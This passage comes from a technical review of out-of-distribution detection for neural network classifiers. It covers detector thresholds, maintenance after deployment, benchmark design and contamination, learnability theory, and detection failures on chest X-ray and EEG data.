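The experimental results are broadly consistent with the arithmetic. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several fields on corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The largest softmax probability did best overall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class probabilities best detected errors on familiar images. On convolutional networks, feature-based scores became more competitive as the unfamiliar images became less similar to the training data.

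Real detectors do somewhat better than the second row suggests, because many of their false alarms fall on inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway. In CIFAR-10 tests, *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that every detector separated unfamiliar images much better from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones. The same effect may explain why, in *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, detectors with an average AUROC near chance still ranked inputs by prediction error better than random abstention in most settings.

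Confidence alone isn't a safe basis for abstaining either. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested 16 abstention methods on images that were very unlikely to come from the training distribution. On one set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly everything at every setting.

A system can use two thresholds, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely error, and answer only if the input passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that adding an unfamiliarity score to the softmax probability helped clearly with inputs far from the training data but only slightly with those near it. One of their measures uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, whereas a builder has to choose both before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. On this measure, two scores can't do worse than one, because setting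 one threshold low enough switches it off, so a small gain is weak evidence that the second score helps.

### Upkeep after deployment

The conformal guarantee no longer holds when ordinary traffic changes, because new inputs are then not exchangeable with the held-out ones. An easy way to watch for such a change is to track the share of inputs flagged each day. It's best to compare this share with the share in the first weeks of use rather than with the nominal 5%, since the true false-alarm rate may have been 4% or 6% from the start.

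A rise in the share of inputs flagged can have different causes. In the base-rate example, the system flags 5.75% of inputs. If unfamiliar inputs became five times as common, it would flag 8.75%. If familiar scores were normally distributed and drifted upward by a quarter of a standard deviation, perhaps because of a new camera, it would flag about 8.9%. Someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs to find out which has happened. A sample of accepted inputs is useful too, because some changes lower the scores.

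If the inputs have drifted but the classifier still handles them well, a new threshold from recent familiar data may be enough. Choosing that data takes care:

- Using all recent traffic hides the problem. A threshold at its 95th percentile flags 5% of inputs even if a fifth of them are unfamiliar.
- Using only accepted inputs makes the detector stricter each time. The first threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the second accepts 95% of those, and the tenth accepts only about 60% of the original familiar inputs, even if nothing has changed.

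A random sample of traffic, with a person removing the unfamiliar inputs, avoids both problems.

A single threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates for different classes. If 90% of familiar inputs belong to a common class with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the rest belong to a rare class with a rate of 32%, the overall rate is still 5%. The builder can instead set a threshold for each predicted class, using the held-out inputs that the network assigns to that class. The thresholds are based on the predicted class because the true class of a new input is unknown.

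Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves less data for each threshold. With 99 held-out inputs for a class and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With fewer than 19, no input can get a p-value as low as 0.05, so the detector could never flag anything in that class at the 5% level. Rare classes may have to share a threshold. Raising the threshold for a rare class also lets through more unfamiliar inputs that the network assigns to it.

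The builder must refit the detector, by recomputing the means and covariance or the stored features, after any change to the network's weights. The same applies when the builder adds a class or decides that a new kind of input, such as images from a new scanner, should count as familiar. Every refit requires a new threshold, because even a small addition to a nearest-neighbor detector's stored features can lower the scores of other inputs. The held-out inputs used to set the threshold must again stay out of the fit. If the classifier performs badly on the new inputs, it needs retraining first, since refitting the detector alone would only stop the system from flagging them.

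## Testing a detector and finding what it misses

A poor choice of test data can make a weak detector look good or a good one look weak. A sound test of an image detector has five steps:

1. Choose several near and several far datasets, including the kinds of input the system may really receive.
2. Look through a sample of each dataset and remove images that show familiar classes.
3. Tune the detector on familiar data alone, or on unfamiliar classes that the test leaves out.
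4. Add a few blank, single-color and random-noise images.
5. Report each dataset separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Near and far test sets

OpenOOD is a widely used collection of such tests. In the first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), the near datasets differ from the familiar one only in their classes, while the far ones also differ obviously in style or subject. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the collection to ImageNet:

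| Familiar data | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the unfamiliar datasets by meaning. Instead, they called a dataset "near" if existing detectors did badly on it. In the ImageNet tests, near images are therefore harder to detect by definition.

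Many detectors have settings to tune, and some earlier researchers, including Lee and colleagues in 2018, tuned them on images from the unfamiliar test datasets. OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate images for tuning, which for the CIFAR tests are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 classes that the test leaves out. It also corrects a mistake in the earlier version. The unfamiliar images that version offered for training shared classes with the test images, so a detector trained on them only had to recognize classes it had already seen.

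Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, tuned every detector on random noise, which kept the test data out of the tuning. But noise is often so easy to detect that it may not show which settings work on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

A detector that shouldn't flag changes in style or image quality also needs to be tested on those changes. The "full-spectrum" version of OpenOOD v1.5 adds blurred or restyled pictures of familiar classes to the familiar test data, and the detector should accept them. All the current methods performed much worse on this version than on the standard test.

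### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar data

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of the datasets that researchers use to test detectors on images outside ImageNet's classes. Many of the images showed objects from those classes. Some came from a class that overlaps with one of ImageNet's, such as "hayfield", which falls under ImageNet's "hay". Others included a familiar object by chance, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

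The last two columns of this table are calculated from the first. They describe a perfect detector that treats these images like any other familiar ones, so it accepts 95% of them.

| Dataset | Images with familiar objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 70% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 72% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 79% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 87% |
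| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 98% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 99% |

A detector can do better than these limits only by rejecting images of familiar objects. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector, for example, accepted 10.9% of the images in Textures. If a quarter of all Textures images contain familiar objects, the detector must have wrongly rejected more than half of that quarter, and those mistakes improved its score.

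The contamination can also lower the scores of better networks. In one image of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognized a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted its confidence as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognized nothing and was marked correct for rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the largest softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. The original dataset had therefore understated the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance.

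In these counts, an image is familiar if any familiar object is visible, even in the background. A builder who cares only about the main subject would remove fewer images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, to follow the strict rule. They checked every image themselves, displaying a network's five best guesses beside it to help them remember the 1,000 class names. They also looked up doubtful cases. For instance, they kept northern elephant seals because these are not sea lions. But 64 hand-picked classes are not a random sample of what a detector might encounter. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a broader dataset, ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes, also checked by people. SSB-hard is still one of the two near datasets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, so its results need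 particular caution.

NINCO includes synthetic images for the fourth step. Many detectors failed on these supposedly easy images, especially detectors that did well on photographs. Scaling features to unit length fixed this problem for the Mahalanobis distance on the three networks in *Mahalanobis++*. None of these tests covers attackers, who can often shift an input's score by making small changes to the input.

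### The best detector depends on the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier released a broad comparison in November 2025 and have since revised it. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, using four familiar datasets. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's features. SVHN was in the middle group when CIFAR was the familiar data but in the far group when Tiny ImageNet was.

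No score was best in every test. On the convolutional network, scores computed from the logits did best on images similar to the training data, and scores that use the geometry of the features did better as the images became less similar. On the transformer, some of the best scores measured how much of a feature lies outside the main directions of the training features. The Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features was rarely among the best scores in these tests. But in a separate set of tests on ImageNet networks, it was the best score more often than any other, winning in 34% of cases compared with 6% for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

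Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would suit a new network without using any unfamiliar images. They took eight measurements of its training features and output weights related to neural collapse, including how tightly each class gathers around its mean, how evenly the class means are spaced, and how closely the means line up with the output weights. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression on the first convolutional network to predict when that score was competitive. They then applied the regressions unchanged to a different convolutional network, a ResNet-18, and obtained a shortlist of about eight scores for each trained model.

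To judge a shortlist, they took its best score and measured how far it fell short of the best of all 22. The unit is a variant of the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better:

| Choice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single score, used everywhere | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same length | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

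The predicted shortlist reduced the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with the strongest single score. That comparison favors the shortlist, because a list of eight scores has eight chances to include a good one. Compared with random lists of the same length, the reduction was still 36% for near and middle images and 65% for far ones, so familiar features contain some information about which detector will work. But the builder still has to choose one score from the list. The prediction also did not carry over well to other kinds of network, since random shortlists did about as well on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers.

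### Do these detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that distance detectors have a problem that a different score would not fix. A builder wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but the detector measures only whether the input's features are far from the training features. Nothing in a classifier's training ensures that the two match.

The simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When the model was given pictures of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

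To find out how much information larger networks lack, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. They tested the oracle on held-out images using four networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data. On the harder unfamiliar datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, meaning that no detector using those features could avoid it.

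That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear. If unfamiliar features formed a ring around the familiar ones, no straight line would separate the two groups, but distance from the familiar mean would separate them perfectly. But with hundreds of feature directions, a linear classifier is usually a good guide to what the features contain.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, directions that add only noise can obscure it. Li and colleagues pooled the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and found the directions with the most variance. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, keeping whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across the four networks. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

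Using the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is also meant to ignore unhelpful directions, worked better than the plain distance for the ResNets but helped the transformers little or not at all.

Some of this gain is possible without unfamiliar data. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the highest-variance directions of the training features, the Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but it was still not among the leading scores on those networks.

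**Gaussians that fit familiar images worse can detect unfamiliar ones better.** Li and colleagues also fitted the usual class Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the shared covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images steadily worsened, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose throughout. With the identity matrix, the Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary Euclidean distance, which doesn't divide by the variances. Dividing by the small variances therefore hurt detection more than it helped on this network.

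They explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same spread. The model is a normal distribution with mean μ, so a value's score is its distance from μ. The best fit is μ = 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving μ far to the left makes the fit very poor but raises AUROC to 92.1%, because larger values now always get higher scores.

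The example can also be used against their argument, because moving μ to the left helps only if we already know that the unfamiliar values lie to the right. If the unfamiliar values had a mean of −2 instead, the badly fitted model would score 7.9%, while the well-fitted one would still score 85.5%.

Generative models have the same problem. Li and colleagues scored images with a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, using its error in removing added noise to approximate the likelihood. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately, even though it had not been trained on that dataset.

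A model can also be accurate about details that don't help it detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the familiar data contain 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, with cats and dogs equally common overall. Each cat breed then makes up 5% of the data and each dog breed 0.05%. A model that learned these shares perfectly would make every dog look 100 times less familiar than every cat, but that difference wouldn't help it detect a horse.

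### Why detectors often work anyway

The best first reply to Li and colleagues is that a single Gaussian fitted to features from the large, frozen DINOv3 model separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 97.0%. Their dog example uses a network that learned only three classes, and broader training preserves much more information about the input. An input far from the training features does not always come from a different distribution, but with good features it often does.

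Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but emphasize that even the largest DINOv2 they tested had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and that this error shrank very slowly as networks grew. The same figure can also be read favorably, since an AUROC near 95% would mean that the features contain most of the information a linear classifier needs. The larger problem is that the best real detector remained well below the oracle, mostly because of unhelpful directions. Some high scores should also be discounted, because ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K and AUROC jumped for networks trained on that dataset.

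The oracle also sets an unattainable standard, because it was trained on the unfamiliar images. Training a classifier on such images works only if they resemble the ones it receives later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

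I think Li and colleagues are right that no classifier-based detector comes with a guarantee. Their results show that a builder can't conclude from a detector's good performance on five datasets that it will catch a sixth kind of input, but not that such detectors are useless.

### When detection can be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a guarantee is possible, developing a theory they first published in 2022. The theory uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. In this framework, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, is very likely to come close to the best possible detector, whichever of the allowed distributions the data come from.

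Fang and colleagues derive a condition that every learnable problem must meet and prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. Detection is hard to learn because the training data contain no unfamiliar examples, so two problems can have identical training data but need opposite detectors. The same difficulty underlies the proof, discussed earlier with generative models, that no detector beats chance on every unfamiliar distribution. Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind some of their impossibility results may not hold in practice.

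Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a single number of training examples is enough for every allowed distribution, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the distribution. Several problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable.

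Suppose familiar values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar values always lie at least a distance r outside that range. A nearest-neighbor detector ranks all of them correctly once every segment of length r within the range contains a training example. For 99% probability of this, about 70 examples are enough when r = 0.1, and about 11,500 when r = 0.001. For any given r, some finite number of examples is enough for this detector, but no single number is enough for every r.

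More data helps here only because a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar values. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, the features of cats and dogs overlap, so giving the detector more cat pictures would not help.

### Failures on chest X-rays

In medicine, the signs of an unfamiliar input can be small, and the usual feature layer may not capture them. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a ResNet-18 that classifies chest X-rays. They added gray squares or white rings to the scans. The two shapes were easiest to detect at different depths, and weighting the layers to suit one shape worsened detection of the other.

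They then tested two real differences. One network had been trained on scans without pacemakers or other support devices and received scans with pacemakers. The other had been trained only on men's scans and received women's. The AUROCs were:

| Where the distance was computed | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Sum over all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
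| Sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The last hidden layer, the standard choice, was little better than chance. The best layer was different for each task, and finding it required the unfamiliar scans. Adding up the other layers came close without such tuning.

Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running a separate detector for each of four stages of the network and flagging a scan if any score exceeds its threshold. Each threshold would have to be higher than usual, because four independent detectors that each flagged 5% of familiar scans would together flag about 18.5%.

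### Failures on brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, made recordings unfamiliar by imitating technical mistakes, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. They used two clinical datasets, TUAB and CAUEEG, each with over 1,000 patients. They compared the Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features with SITN, a score they had helped develop. SITN uses a generative model to turn a recording into noise and checks whether the result looks like the expected Gaussian noise. For one strong version of each change, the AUROCs were:

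| Change | Mahalanobis, TUAB | Mahalanobis, CAUEEG | SITN, TUAB | SITN, CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 65.4% | 64.0% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| All electrodes shuffled | 77.5% | 79.9% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Different reference electrode | 85.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Slow waves filtered out | 28.5% | 15.3% | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| Fast waves filtered out | 54.1% | 51.9% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

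Filtering out slow waves made recordings look more familiar than the originals. Even with mild filtering, the Mahalanobis distance performed well below chance, at 34.8% on TUAB and 26.3% on CAUEEG, and stronger filtering lowered its performance further. Bomatter and Gouk don't explain why. Slow waves make up much of an EEG signal's strength, so removing them may weaken the network's activations and shorten its features, which would reduce the distance, as happens with blank images. An easy test would be to scale the features to unit length.

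Plain likelihood failed the same way it had on images. Doubling the sampling rate makes the model's input smoother, and the AUROC on TUAB fell to 14.3%. Completely flat recordings had the highest likelihoods.

Bomatter and Gouk see their results as strong support for Li and colleagues, because scores based on the classifier's outputs were mostly close to chance. The Mahalanobis results support that view only in part. The Mahalanobis distance reached 92.5% after a change of reference electrode, which shows that the classifier's features retained a good deal of information about that change. SITN's results are impressive, but researchers who did not develop it need to confirm them.

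The study also measured whether detection prevented wrong diagnoses on TUAB, where the classifier decides whether a recording is normal. Its accuracy was 80.5% on the original recordings but 67.5% when half of the inputs had the wrong sampling rate. Bomatter and Gouk set SITN's threshold using familiar data alone, aiming to reject 1% of familiar recordings, and set a second threshold on the softmax probability. On the mixed recordings, the results were:

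| Rule for abstaining | Recordings answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low softmax probability | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| High SITN score | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Either one | 43.7% | 84.1% |

SITN removed nearly all the altered recordings and restored the original accuracy. The softmax probability missed most of the altered recordings but identified difficult original ones, so combining the two methods gave the most accurate answers.
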